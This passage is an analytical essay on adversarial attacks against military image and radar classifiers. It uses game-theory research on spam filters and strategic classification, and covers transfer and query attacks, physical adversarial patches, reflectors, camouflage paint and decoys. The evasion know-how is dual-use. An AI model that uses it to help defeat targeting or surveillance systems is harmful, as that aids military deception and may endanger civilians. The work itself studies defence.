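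Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat, because owners keep their weights secret and can limit the number of queries. The attacker mainly needs training data like the target's, which often comes from public sources. A military may keep its best images secret, but the enemy has plenty of photographs of its own launchers. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks come with no guarantee of success, so a crew that tested its paint only on a substitute model could not be sure it would fool the real classifier.

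Even one fact about the target can help an attacker a great deal. In Fenaux and colleagues' results for small images, averaged over nine attacks, that fact was whether the target had been hardened against attack.

| | Error without attack | Error with an ordinary stand-in | Error with a hardened stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| Hardened target | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |

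Choosing the right kind of stand-in raises the error rate of an ordinary classifier by about 51 percentage points, but that of a hardened one by only 6.5. A leak would therefore do far more harm to the owner of an ordinary classifier, even though that classifier makes half as many errors as the hardened one when nobody attacks it.

A defender who chooses well gains little from keeping this secret. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker pick the best combination of attack and stand-in, the defender lost 0.18 percentage points by disclosing it on the larger images and nothing on the smaller ones. The 0.18-point loss arose because the game required a defender who disclosed anything to commit to one type of classifier. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a defender who drew the type at random and disclosed only the odds would have lost nothing.

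The attacker in these games learns whether the target has a defence, but not how the defence works. According to *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), many defences proved vulnerable once attackers knew how they worked, and stronger attacks have repeatedly bypassed newly proposed defences. A low error rate against attackers who didn't know about a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence will still work once attackers discover it.

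### Learning about a classifier by querying it

Lowd and Meek worked out how many queries an attacker needs if it can send any message to a spam filter and see whether the filter blocks it. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. It needs to find a version of its advertisement that gets through with few changes, which doesn't require a full copy of the filter.

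They studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can change one feature at a time, see where the verdict flips, and so estimate how much weight each feature carries. The number of queries grows only moderately with the number of features. If each unit of change has a fixed price, the cheapest disguise alters a single feature, the one with the most weight for its price. (Brückner and Scheffer's squared penalty spread the change over every feature instead.)

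Features that are only present or absent, such as words, are harder for an attacker to learn about. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the classifier's decision is NP-hard, like the two-level problems described earlier. But an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible doesn't need to know this, because a fairly simple search always finds a disguise that changes at most twice the minimum number.

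They tested an improved version of this search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The table gives the median number of queries in the successful runs.

| Words the attacker could use | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
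| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

In more than half of these runs, the disguise cost within 17% of the minimum, and none cost more than 50% above it. The search could not start in 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the other filter, because Lowd and Meek let the attacker swap words only in the body of the message at that stage. They thought a real spammer could probably get around this restriction.

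A spammer with a test account can easily send 9,000 messages. An enemy that painted one launcher a day and drove it past the fielder's drones would need almost 25 years to make as many queries. But if it recovered a drone with a working classifier, it could show the classifier photographs in a workshop and finish far sooner. The need for so many queries therefore protects the fielder only while the enemy has to make them on the battlefield. The exact counts don't carry over to neural networks, which aren't linear, and Lowd and Meek didn't design their search to use as few queries as possible.

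Researchers who studied attacks on email filters left open how much an attacker could learn by watching a filter without sending test messages, and whether knowledge of a frequently retrained filter would still be useful the next day. Both questions matter more in war than in email, because an army can seldom send test queries to its opponent's classifier, and the opponent may retrain it often.

### When neither side sees the other's move

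Both sides may also choose at the same time, an intermediate case between an enemy who sees everything and one who has to guess. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) first described the contest between a spam filter and email senders this way, and Brückner and colleagues developed the idea in their 2012 paper. The two sides have much the same cost functions as in the Stackelberg version.

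The senders in this game can't see the filter, but they know the designer's costs and every filter the designer could choose. The designer likewise knows the senders' costs and options. The model also assumes that each side minimizes its own cost and that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

The last assumption is needed because a game with two equilibria can end badly if each player follows a different one. If everybody drives on the left, nobody wants to switch, and the same is true if everybody drives on the right. But if one driver keeps left and an oncoming driver keeps right, they crash, even though each is following an equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues note that similar mismatches between a filter and its senders can cause arbitrarily large losses for either side.

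They prove that at least one equilibrium exists if both sides' losses are smooth and convex, their penalties are bowl-shaped, and their possible moves form a bounded set without gaps. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two loss curves must also bend equally at every score, and the penalties must be strong enough. (There is a further technical condition on how the costs of different messages interact.) In the simplest logistic version, it is enough that

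λ × ρ ≥ 1,

where λ is the designer's penalty on large weights and ρ is the senders' penalty on changing messages. If ρ falls from 2 to 0.5, λ has to rise from 0.5 to 2. In other words, the easier it is to disguise a message, the less the filter should rely on large weights.

Christian Kanzow found an error in Brückner and Scheffer's first proof of uniqueness, and the 2012 paper replaced that proof. The paper also tested cases where the condition fails. Searches from different starting points still reached the same equilibrium when λ × ρ was as low as a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or a sixteenth, some searches did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

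When the equilibrium consists of one definite filter and one definite way of altering each message, a spy is of little use to the senders, because they are already making their best reply to the filter. The launcher game lacks this protection. Its two models are separate options with nothing in between, and neither is stable on its own, so the equilibrium depends on a random draw, and a spy can reveal the result.

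An enemy who doesn't play the equilibrium causes a different problem. Brückner and colleagues compared ordinary filters with Nash filters against simulated senders who left their messages unchanged or altered them as the equilibrium prescribes. These are the logistic filters' scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Mail collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
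|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better whenever the senders altered their mail and worse whenever they didn't. On the email provider's messages, its score was 0.013 higher when they did and 0.033 lower when they didn't, so its average score would be higher only if the chance that the senders adapt were above about 72%. On the mailing lists, that threshold is 14%. Preparing for an adaptive enemy can therefore lower a classifier's average score if the enemy may not react.

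The comparison somewhat favors the ordinary filter, because the simulated senders altered their mail in response to the Nash filter. Senders who had studied the ordinary filter would probably have lowered its score further.

Brückner and colleagues also tried to estimate ρ by testing filters on the most recent training mail, which should be most like future mail. Changing ρ barely changed the scores on that mail, although it did affect scores on the later test mail. A military that fields a classifier may likewise learn very little from its existing images about how readily the enemy will change.

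### Models held in reserve

Radar engineers have long dealt with enemies who study their equipment. In peacetime, foreign aircraft and ships record a radar's signals, and their engineers use the recordings to program jammers against it. Armed forces therefore give some radars extra frequencies or signal patterns, called wartime reserve modes, that operators keep switched off until a war starts. They keep similar reserves in jammers and other electronic equipment.

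A military could treat classifiers the same way. It might fly model A on patrols and exercises, where the enemy can study it, and keep model B on a protected computer. An enemy that had prepared for model A would start the war with its launchers disguised, and model B would miss 20% of them. Suppose the enemy took ten days to notice and switch to netting, which would raise model B's miss rate to 40%. Over a 100-day campaign, the average miss rate would be (10 × 20% + 90 × 40%)/100 = 38%, only two percentage points lower than if model B had been deployed openly. Keeping model B in reserve would be worthwhile mainly if those first ten days mattered much more than the rest.

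This plan also works only if the enemy doesn't expect it. An enemy who suspects that the patrols are for show may cover its launchers with nets from the start. If the fielder found out in time, it would then do better to leave model A on the drones.

Secrecy also makes a reserve model harder to check. The fielder can secretly measure its error rate on random samples, but fewer people can look for presentations that defeat it if fewer know it exists. A radar crew that has never used a reserve mode in an exercise may find faults in it only when the war begins, and the same could happen with a classifier.

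### The slower side leads

Which side reacts to the other depends on how quickly each can change. A Stackelberg model treats the fielder as the leader because it deploys a classifier and the enemy then reacts. But if the fielder can replace the classifier every day and the enemy repaints only once a year, the fielder is the one reacting.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models two sides that learn from repeated play, with one side updating many times for each update by the other. The faster side has time to settle on its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side does best to choose as a leader would, with that eventual response in mind. Zrnic and colleagues proved that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower side as leader if the gap in speed is large enough and certain conditions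 hold on how both sides learn and on their cost functions.

A spam filter's owner might retrain it every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their messages only once a week. Most of the week's messages will then meet a retrained filter, so the spammers should choose the message that does best after retraining, even if another would do better against today's filter. Some groups of ride-sharing drivers have used the same reasoning, signing off together so that the pricing program detects a shortage and raises fares, then signing back on. An enemy who knew that a military retrained its classifier on every new paint scheme might likewise choose paint for its effect on the next model.

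In a zero-sum game, reacting is never worse than leading, so speed is an advantage. The launcher game shows how large that advantage is. Suppose each side switches to its best response to the other's current choice, and takes a certain number of days to switch. Play then cycles, much as the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment kept returning to the same words.

| Model | Presentation | Miss rate | How long it lasts |
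|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disguised | 60% | Until the fielder reacts |
| B | Disguised | 20% | Until the enemy reacts |
| B | Netted | 40% | Until the fielder reacts |
| A | Netted | 10% | Until the enemy reacts |

If the fielder needs F days to react and the enemy needs E days, the average miss rate over the cycle is

(50% × F + 15% × E)/(F + E).

With equal reaction times, this comes to 32.5%. If the fielder takes ten times as long as the enemy to react, it is 46.8%, which is worse than the 40% from leaving model B in place. Chasing the enemy is better than keeping model B only if the fielder's reaction time is less than 2.5 times the enemy's. A slower fielder does better to choose a model as a leader would.

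The enemy can also stop switching. If it keeps its launchers disguised, the fielder settles on model B and misses 20%. This is better for the enemy than continuing the cycle only if the fielder reacts more than six times as fast as the enemy. So the 20% and 40% calculated earlier for a fixed order of moves apply when one side is much faster. When the speeds are closer, the average miss rate is between the two.

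Outside zero-sum games, one side's faster reaction can help both sides. Zrnic and colleagues studied a program that predicts a number from people's features, where the people want high predictions and can shift their features by up to a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 2 and the true relationship between features and outcomes has a strength of 1. If the program moves first, everyone shifts by the full 2, the program's avoidable loss is 0.4, and the people's predictions rise by 0.4. If the people move first and the program retrains in response, they shift by only 1, because a bigger shift would lead the program to give their features too little weight. The avoidable loss falls to 0.25, and the predictions rise by 0.5.

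That result depends on the costs in the example, and in other games the fielder may prefer to lead. The result also assumes that the program's owner can see how people behave and how quickly they change. Online platforms have the data for this, but a military may have only a few images of an enemy's new disguise.

### Reaction times in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides are trying to adapt faster than the other, one by retraining quickly and the other by changing paint. Schuyler Moore's contrast between six months of retraining and a new disguise the next day was an illustration of a danger rather than a measurement. If those figures applied to the launcher game, the average miss rate would be 49.8%, and the fielder would do better to leave model B alone.

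An analyst would need to know when a new paint scheme appeared, when a retrained model reached the drones, and when the crews next changed their paint to tell which side reacts faster. Photographs make the first date fairly clear for the striped trucks, but both armies have good reason to hide the other two dates. Reports from the war are therefore good evidence that reaction times matter, but they don't show which side is ahead.

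Retraining is only part of the fielder's reaction time. The fielder also has to notice the new presentation, collect and label images of it, test the retrained classifier and load it onto the drones. The enemy may be slow as well. A crew can repaint one truck in a day, but an army needs much longer to repaint thousands.

Testing a classifier can take up much of the time before the enemy changes its disguise again. With 400 confirmed images of launchers in a new disguise, a measured miss rate of 20% is probably within about 4 percentage points of the true rate. If the fielder gets 20 such images a day, collecting them takes 20 days. If the enemy changes its paint every two weeks, the measured rate would be out of date before the test was finished. The average miss rate over a whole cycle would stay valid for longer, because it depends on how fast each side reacts and how well the models do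 against the whole range of disguises.

### When a better model gives a worse result

A fielder that can switch models quickly needs several to choose from. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) shows that adding models can't hurt a fielder that commits to one before the enemy responds. The fielder can still commit to the model it would have chosen before, and the enemy will respond in the same way. Adding models also does no harm in zero-sum games with a Nash equilibrium. In other games, a fielder that moves at the same time as the enemy, or after it, can end up worse off with more models.

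In an invented example, disguising a launcher burdens the enemy as much as a 12-percentage-point drop in the miss rate would, and the side fielding the classifier has two models, C and D.

| | Misses netted launchers | Misses disguised launchers | Enemy's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20% | 30% | Netting |
| Model D | 10% | 25% | Disguise |

Disguise gains the enemy 10 points against model C and 15 against model D, and only the larger gain is worth the trouble. A fielder who has only model C therefore faces undisguised launchers and misses 20% of them. Suppose the fielder also has model D, which is better against both disguised and undisguised launchers. If it can switch models unseen, the enemy knows that the fielder will always prefer model D, so the enemy disguises its launchers and the miss rate rises to 25%. The result is the same if the enemy moves first and the fielder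 reacts. The fielder can keep the miss rate at 20% only if it can commit to model C.

Handina and Mazumdar proved that a learner can often lower its loss by giving up some of its models. Their theorem covers smooth games with one Nash equilibrium, under some conditions on the costs, and it applies when another outcome would be better for the learner and no worse for the other side. Finding out which models to give up may be difficult, because the proof uses the other side's costs, which the learner may not know.

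They also describe a population that objects to a classifier's use of certain personal features and adds random noise to its data if the classifier uses them. Suppose there are two categories, and a classifier that ignores those features is wrong 10% of the time. If the population turns 30% of the data into random noise, a classifier that uses every feature will be wrong at least 15% of the time.

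Repeated retraining can lead a fielder into this trap. Suppose it starts with model C and collects images of netted launchers. Model D does better on those images, so the fielder switches to it. The enemy then disguises its launchers. On the next set of images, model D misses 25% of them, while model C would have missed 30%. The fielder sees no reason to switch back, and the miss rate stays at 25%.

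*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models whose use changes the data they are applied to. It calls a model like D performatively stable, because D is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Model C is performatively optimal, because it has the lowest error once the enemy has responded to it. Stability is easier to check, since the fielder needs only the data produced by the model already in use. To confirm that a model is optimal, the fielder would have to know how the enemy would respond to every alternative.

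The example also shows that assuming the enemy has full knowledge can be too optimistic. If the fielder secretly uses model C while the enemy expects model D, the enemy disguises its launchers and model C misses 30% of them, compared with 20% if the enemy had known about model C. The fielder would want to reveal its choice and convince the enemy that it won't switch to model D later. A slow approval process for new models would make this commitment easier to believe.

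## How much does the answer depend on what deception costs the enemy?

An enemy disguises its launchers only if it gains more from the disguise than it gives up. The manipulation cost is the money, time or military usefulness the enemy loses by changing how something appears to the classifier. The side fielding the classifier needs an estimate of this cost to predict the enemy's best response, and usually has to guess it.

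### Three ways to limit the enemy

One common approach prices each change and adds up the prices, as Dalvi and colleagues did for each word their spammer added. This suits materials and labour, since two nets cost about twice as much as one. Like the spammer, a crew would look for the cheapest disguise that works and skip it if it cost too much.

A quadratic penalty, like the one in Brückner and Scheffer's game, barely penalizes small changes and severely penalizes large ones, so the enemy alters almost everything a little. This is plausible for changes to a launcher's size, since a few centimetres of panelling hardly matter but a metre may stop it fitting under a bridge. It fits a tarpaulin poorly, because covering the launcher takes the crew the same few minutes however much the tarpaulin changes its appearance.

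Adversarial training usually sets a hard limit on the total change an enemy can make, with no penalty for changes within that limit. Launchers do face some limits of this kind, because they have to fit on the road and raise their missiles. But an enemy in such a model will change as much as the limit allows for even the slightest gain, so the model cannot represent a crew that skips an available disguise because it is in a hurry.

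The choice among these can change the forecast for the same launcher. Suppose its score has to fall by 5, each unit of repainting lowers it by 2, and each unit of reshaping lowers it by 1.

- At a price of 1 per unit, the crew repaints by 2.5 units and leaves the shape alone.
- With a penalty on squared changes, it repaints by 2 units and reshapes by 1, for a penalty of 5 instead of 6.25.
- With a hard limit of 2 units in all, the score can fall by only 4, so no disguise works.

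The cost of deception also depends on whether a vehicle is moving, hiding or firing. The delay in unboxing a launcher matters little during a week in hiding but a great deal when the crew has to fire. Whoever fields the classifier could set a separate cost for each activity, but would then have several costs to guess.

### A small error near the tipping point

Suppose a miss is worth 1 to the enemy, netting a launcher costs 0.05, disguising it costs c, and leaving it bare costs nothing. With the miss rates used earlier, the enemy's payoffs are as follows.

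| Presentation | Against model A | Against model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Netted | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Disguised | 0.60 − c | 0.20 − c |

The enemy always uses nets against model B, which misses 40%. Against model A, it uses nets if the cost c is above 0.55 and disguise if c is below that. Model A is clearly the right choice when c is 0.56, because it misses only 10%, but model B is better when c is 0.54, because model A then misses 60%.

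A fielder that estimates the enemy's cost of deception at 0.56 when it is actually 0.54 will deploy model A and miss 60% of launchers when it could have missed 40%. The opposite mistake leads it to deploy model B and miss 40% when it could have missed 10%. Nobody can estimate an enemy's costs to the nearest hundredth. The fielder could time its own crews as they box in a vehicle, but it would still have to work out how much chance of survival the enemy would give up to save an hour of work. Watching the enemy helps a little. If crews disguise their launchers against model A, the cost must be below 0.55, but the fielder can't tell how far below.

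Guessing low on the enemy's costs to be safe doesn't reliably work either. Suppose netting costs 0.05 and disguise 0.54, but a cautious fielder assumes 0 and 0.52. The fielder expects the enemy to gain 0.10 from netting and 0.08 from disguise, so it predicts nets and deploys model A. The enemy actually gains 0.05 from netting and 0.06 from disguise, so it chooses disguise, and model A misses 60%.

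### Is the jump typical?

The jump in the example is so sharp partly because every crew has the same costs. If a share s of crews can disguise a launcher for less than 0.55 and the rest can't, model A's miss rate is 10% + 50% × s. A small mistake about costs then usually has only a small effect on s and therefore on the miss rate. Model A is the better choice as long as s is below 60%.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study a varied population of this sort in *Strategic Classification*. As in the other Stackelberg games, the classifier is chosen first. Their opening example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. But parents can buy books to get their children in. Suppose the school wants children from homes that already have more than 100 books, and every family values a place at the price of 40 books. The school should then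 require 140. Families with more than 100 will buy any they still need, other families will find it too expensive, and the school will admit exactly the children it wanted.

If a place is really worth 50 books, families with more than 90 get in, and the school's only mistake is admitting those with 91 to 100. In this case, a moderate error about costs does only moderate harm.

The method works because the cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between the two states' costs. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable and prove that, for them, a fast algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption in computer science, that no fast method can always find even a local optimum.

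Hardt and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumed costs are wrong. They took 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and gave rough costs to 15 features. The simulated spammers then responded according to different costs. Their classifier still beat an ordinary support vector machine, even when the spammers changed their reviews only slightly. This is encouraging, but the errors in the assumed costs were random, whereas an enemy's real costs might differ from the fielder's guess in the way that does the most damage.

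Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, studied a learner who must commit to one classifier without trying any out first and may be wrong about the costs of manipulating features. If the assumed cost function weighs the features at all differently from the true one, there is some population for which a perfect classifier exists under each function, but any classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than a coin toss under the true ones. The proof picks the population to exploit the error, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't predict how a particular military classifier would perform.

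Their second result concerns a more ordinary population, in which each class follows a bell curve. The extra error from assuming the wrong costs is

Φ(m) − ½ × [Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)].

Here m is the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between the classes, and e is the error in the learner's allowance for how far people will move, both in standard deviations. If m is 2, a learner who knows the costs is wrong 2.3% of the time. An e of 0.1 adds only 0.05 percentage points to that error rate, while an e of 1 adds 5.7 points and an e of 2 adds 22.7.

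So small errors in the allowance are harmless here, but a small error about cost can produce a large error in the allowance when a change costs the enemy little. For example, a fielder might overestimate the cost per unit by 0.01 when facing an enemy willing to spend 1. If the true cost is 0.50, the enemy can shift a feature by 2 units and the fielder expects 1.96. If the true cost is 0.02, the enemy can shift the feature by 50 units and the fielder expects 33. A fielder with limited time should therefore study the changes that cost the enemy least most carefully.

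### Choosing a model for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to stop relying on a single guess. The fielder writes down a set C of costs it considers plausible and chooses

min over f of max over c in C of the error of f when the enemy's costs are c.

They give algorithms that approach this solution for linear classifiers, using a smoother substitute for the error rate. If the fielder in the launcher example thinks disguise costs between 0.50 and 0.60, model A could miss 60% and model B at most 40%, so the rule selects model B.

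That is safe, but if the cost turns out to be 0.58, it leads to many more misses than model A, which would have missed only 10%. A fielder who thought the chance of a cost below 0.55 was less than 60% would expect fewer misses with model A. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise making the set just broad enough to contain the true cost. If the set includes the possibility that every presentation has zero cost, the rule gives the same answer as the earlier min–max calculation, and the fielder's knowledge of costs makes no difference.

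A secret draw does much better here than either model alone. If the fielder uses model A with probability p, the enemy gains 0.35 − 0.30p from netting and 0.20 + 0.40p − c from disguise, so it prefers nets when c is above 0.70p − 0.15. At p = 0.92, this threshold is 0.494. The enemy therefore uses nets at every disguise cost in the fielder's range, and the miss rate is 40% − 30% × 0.92 = 12.4%.

The jump remains. If disguise really costs 0.45, the enemy uses it and the miss rate is 56.8%. But the fielder has given up only 2.4 percentage points to move the tipping point from 0.55 to just below the lowest cost it considers plausible. As before, this depends on the enemy knowing the odds but not the result of the draw.

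### Cheap substitutes

Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* uses features that are mostly either present or absent. This is closer to a crew's actual choices, such as whether to put a net over the launcher, than a smooth scale would be. Each change has a cost to the spammer, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model, and the spammer sends the original message if evasion would exceed a fixed budget.

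Counting the features an enemy changes can badly overstate how hard it is to evade a classifier. A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" has changed two features, yet the message sells just as well. In an experiment on emails from the company Enron, evasion became much easier once the simulated spammer could swap similar words, and easier still as the groups of interchangeable words grew. A military that ignores substitutes will therefore overestimate how many disguises are too difficult for the enemy.

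Launcher crews have substitutes too. If a classifier relies on nets as a sign of hidden launchers, a crew can use cut branches or a farm tarpaulin instead for about the same effort. Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy is to treat each group of substitutes as one feature, which made their filters considerably harder to evade. The equivalent for launchers would be to train the classifier to detect a large object under any kind of cover. They also found that a filter facing an adversary should generally use more features than one tuned on untouched mail, because a filter that relies on a few words is easy to evade.

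A later paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), compares an adversary who stops as soon as the classifier lets it through with one who keeps going, accepting further cost to look more harmless. A crew that doesn't know the classifier's threshold has good reason to keep going. Li and Vorobeychik's method repeatedly retrains the classifier on simulated evasions, and they report that it held up well against several kinds of adversary that differed from the simulated one. Along with Hardt and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that ordinary mistakes about the enemy often do less harm than the worst-case proofs allow.

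All these measures of effort apply to changes in features, but a crew has to change a real object. In *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) distinguish between altering an object and altering a model's description of it. The two can take very different amounts of effort. A crew can change thousands of pixels by spending a few minutes putting up a tarpaulin, but no crew could change three chosen pixels in every photograph taken from every angle.

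### Which attacks can an army carry out?

In a RAND study, Zhang and colleagues examined this question for an enemy hiding one valuable object from a camera, an imaging radar and a system that analyses intercepted speech. They did not include decoys.

Zhang and colleagues designed printed patterns with full knowledge of the three camera-based detectors they wanted to fool. They put the patterns on a Jeep and drove it around while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions confused the detectors at about 100 feet but stopped working higher up, where the camera could no longer resolve them. They estimated that fooling surveillance aircraft at much greater distances would take a pattern at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle.

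They also calculated that even a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would give the vehicle away about once every 3.3 seconds. That assumes the detector's errors in successive frames are independent. Neighbouring frames show the same pattern from almost the same angle, so the errors probably come in long runs, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

In the radar case, simulated reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining on the altered images brought the score back to 56. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could prompt the fielder to send a camera for a closer look.

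The study's evidence that ordinary methods can beat specialised ones comes from its speech case. A program that normally named the right speaker 82% of the time did so 70% of the time against a specialised attack, 56% with added static and 32% when the recording had a lower sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the specialised attack was designed to fool transcription, a different task. Zhang and colleagues ran no such comparison for vehicles. It is sensible to infer from the Jeep's failure at altitude that nets are better value than printed patterns, but they didn't measure this.

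Their evidence on the attacker's knowledge is weaker than their conclusion about it. In an experiment on small pictures, an attacker with full knowledge cut a simple classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data still cut it to 18%. The less informed attacker had to collect data and train a stand-in model, but the attack was only a little less effective. (Both attackers could alter every pixel, so the experiment doesn't show what a crew could do with paint.) When the researchers split the training data among three models, to have spares in case of a leak, each model's accuracy under the less informed attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

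The study's conclusion still matters for the game because it affects which moves the fielder should list. Suppose a laboratory tests the two launcher models only against printed patterns and recommends model B, because it misses 10% and model A misses 50%. But if a pattern costs the enemy 0.50 and a disguise 0.60, a crew facing model A gains nothing from either and 0.05 from a net, so it would use a net. In the field, model A would then miss 10% of the launchers and model B would miss 40%. A test that allows only small, specially computed changes to an image can leave out the enemy's most likely response and so favour the wrong model.

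### What has changed since 2022

Newer experiments make some of RAND's obstacles look smaller. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put a printed pattern of about one square metre, far smaller than a football field, on a car's roof. When filmed from the air, the pattern cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was there to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. However, the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, a fairly old one called YOLOv3, and a detector can still find a vehicle with lower confidence. The result also doesn't remove the problem of distance, since Woo and Lee attribute the roof pattern's success to its staying visible to the camera.

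They also found that strips laid around the car worked best in simulation, but the roof pattern worked best outdoors. A military that relies on digital tests may therefore prepare for an attack that is less effective in the field.

*SAIPAS* (2025) reports that simulated reflector attacks, again made with full knowledge of the model, fooled one radar recogniser 69.1% of the time across changing viewing angles. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studied attackers who had only synthetic radar images. With an improved method, their simulated reflections fooled three recognisers 35.25% of the time on average, up from 26.25%. RAND's knowledge barrier is therefore lower than it was, although both sets of attacks were simulated, and whoever fields a recogniser could still retrain it on the altered images.

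The striped trucks in Ukraine are harder to reconcile with RAND's account. Zhang and colleagues thought it infeasible to work an anti-AI pattern into a moving vehicle's camouflage paint. Russian crews have since tried it, and Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that Todd Humphreys thinks the paint may work better than many people realise. The crews didn't need access to the Ukrainian classifier, only a reasonable guess that its training images contained few striped trucks. Because this attack on AI costs only as much as ordinary paint, a military that fields a classifier can't assume that cheap deception methods won't be aimed at it.

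How much the enemy loses by making its trucks easier for people to spot depends on how many people the fielder keeps watching the drones' video. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating what each attack would cost the enemy and designing systems that raise that cost, for instance by combining sensors. Near a tipping point, even a small increase can have a large benefit. If an extra sensor raised the cost of disguise from 0.54 to 0.56, the fielder could switch openly from model B to model A and cut its miss rate from 40% to 10%.

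Extra sensors help only if the side fielding the classifier combines their readings well. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her, so a simple majority vote among them would have failed too.

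## What if the enemy wants something other than the classifier's failure?

An army usually wants to fire its missiles, move its supplies or exhaust the other side's ammunition, and fooling the classifier matters to it only if it helps achieve those aims. In the launcher example, by contrast, the crews wanted the classifier to miss their launchers, and weighed that only against the effort of hiding them.

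Rios Insua and colleagues describe how security researchers sort attacks by their aim. An integrity violation makes the classifier accept particular harmful items as harmless, for example by mistaking a launcher for a lorry. An availability violation causes so many errors that the owner can no longer use the system. The attacker's motive in both cases may be to make money, damage a reputation or kill people.

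### Different goals call for different error rates

Suppose an enemy has ten launchers and puts out 40 decoys to draw fire. The side using the classifier has 20 missiles and fires one at each object the classifier flags until it runs out. Every missile destroys its target. That side can set the classifier's threshold low or high, with these invented results.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
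| Launchers missed | 20% | 40% |
| Decoys flagged | 80% | 10% |
| Alarms | 8 launchers, 32 decoys | 6 launchers, 4 decoys |
| Launchers that survive, on average | 6 | 4 |

With the low threshold, the classifier misses half as many launchers, but the fielder wastes most of its missiles on decoys. Without the decoys, two launchers would survive at the low threshold and four at the high one. The better setting therefore depends on what the enemy is trying to do.

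An enemy may also want the fielder to hit civilians or the fielder's own troops. The miss rate doesn't measure that risk, and even the false-alarm rate is a poor guide to it, because the enemy may need only one or two disastrous strikes. If 3,000 buses pass in a month and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, the enemy has 30 chances at such a strike. The enemy might also park a real launcher beside a school. The classifier would label the launcher correctly, but the strike could still kill civilians.

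### An enemy in a hurry

Some enemies care more about speed than hiding. Suppose crews can fire much more often from bare launchers, and the enemy values this at b, on a scale where a missed launcher is worth 1. Nets and disguises cost nothing, and the miss rates are the same as before. Against model B, the enemy's payoffs are 0.05 + b for a bare launcher, 0.40 for a netted one and 0.20 for a disguised one.

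If b is 0.5, the enemy's best choice is to leave its launchers bare, and model B misses 5% of them instead of the 40% in the zero-sum analysis. If b is below 0.35, the enemy goes back to using nets, and model B misses 40% again. Model A has a different threshold because it misses so many disguised launchers.

| Value of staying bare | Model A misses | Model B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 60% | 40% |
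| 0.35 to 0.58 | 60% | 5% |
| Above 0.58 | 2% | 5% |

In the last row, model A is the better choice, as it was in the random-sample test. An enemy that never hides its launchers behaves much like the test data. (In the arithmetic, b works like an equal charge on nets and disguises. But to estimate it, the fielder would have to study the enemy's war plans, not the price of netting.)

If the fielder has listed every presentation, the worst case is still a ceiling on the miss rate. Model B can't miss more than 40% of launchers, even if the fielder has completely misunderstood the enemy's goal. But when b is 0.5, this ceiling is eight times the actual rate. It also applies only to misses, so a fielder who worries about decoys needs a separate ceiling for those.

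Relying on the ceiling alone can cause the fielder to miss more launchers than necessary. Suppose b is 0.3, so that the enemy nets its launchers against model B and 40% of them escape notice. If the fielder instead draws model A in secret with probability 2/7, as in the earlier mixed strategy, netting and disguise are each worth 0.314 to the enemy. A bare launcher is worth 0.041 + 0.3 = 0.341, so the enemy leaves its launchers bare and the fielder misses only 4.1% of them. The fielder would still miss 31.4% of netted or disguised launchers, but the draw makes hiding slightly less attractive to the enemy than firing quickly.

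### Thresholds on what the attacker gains

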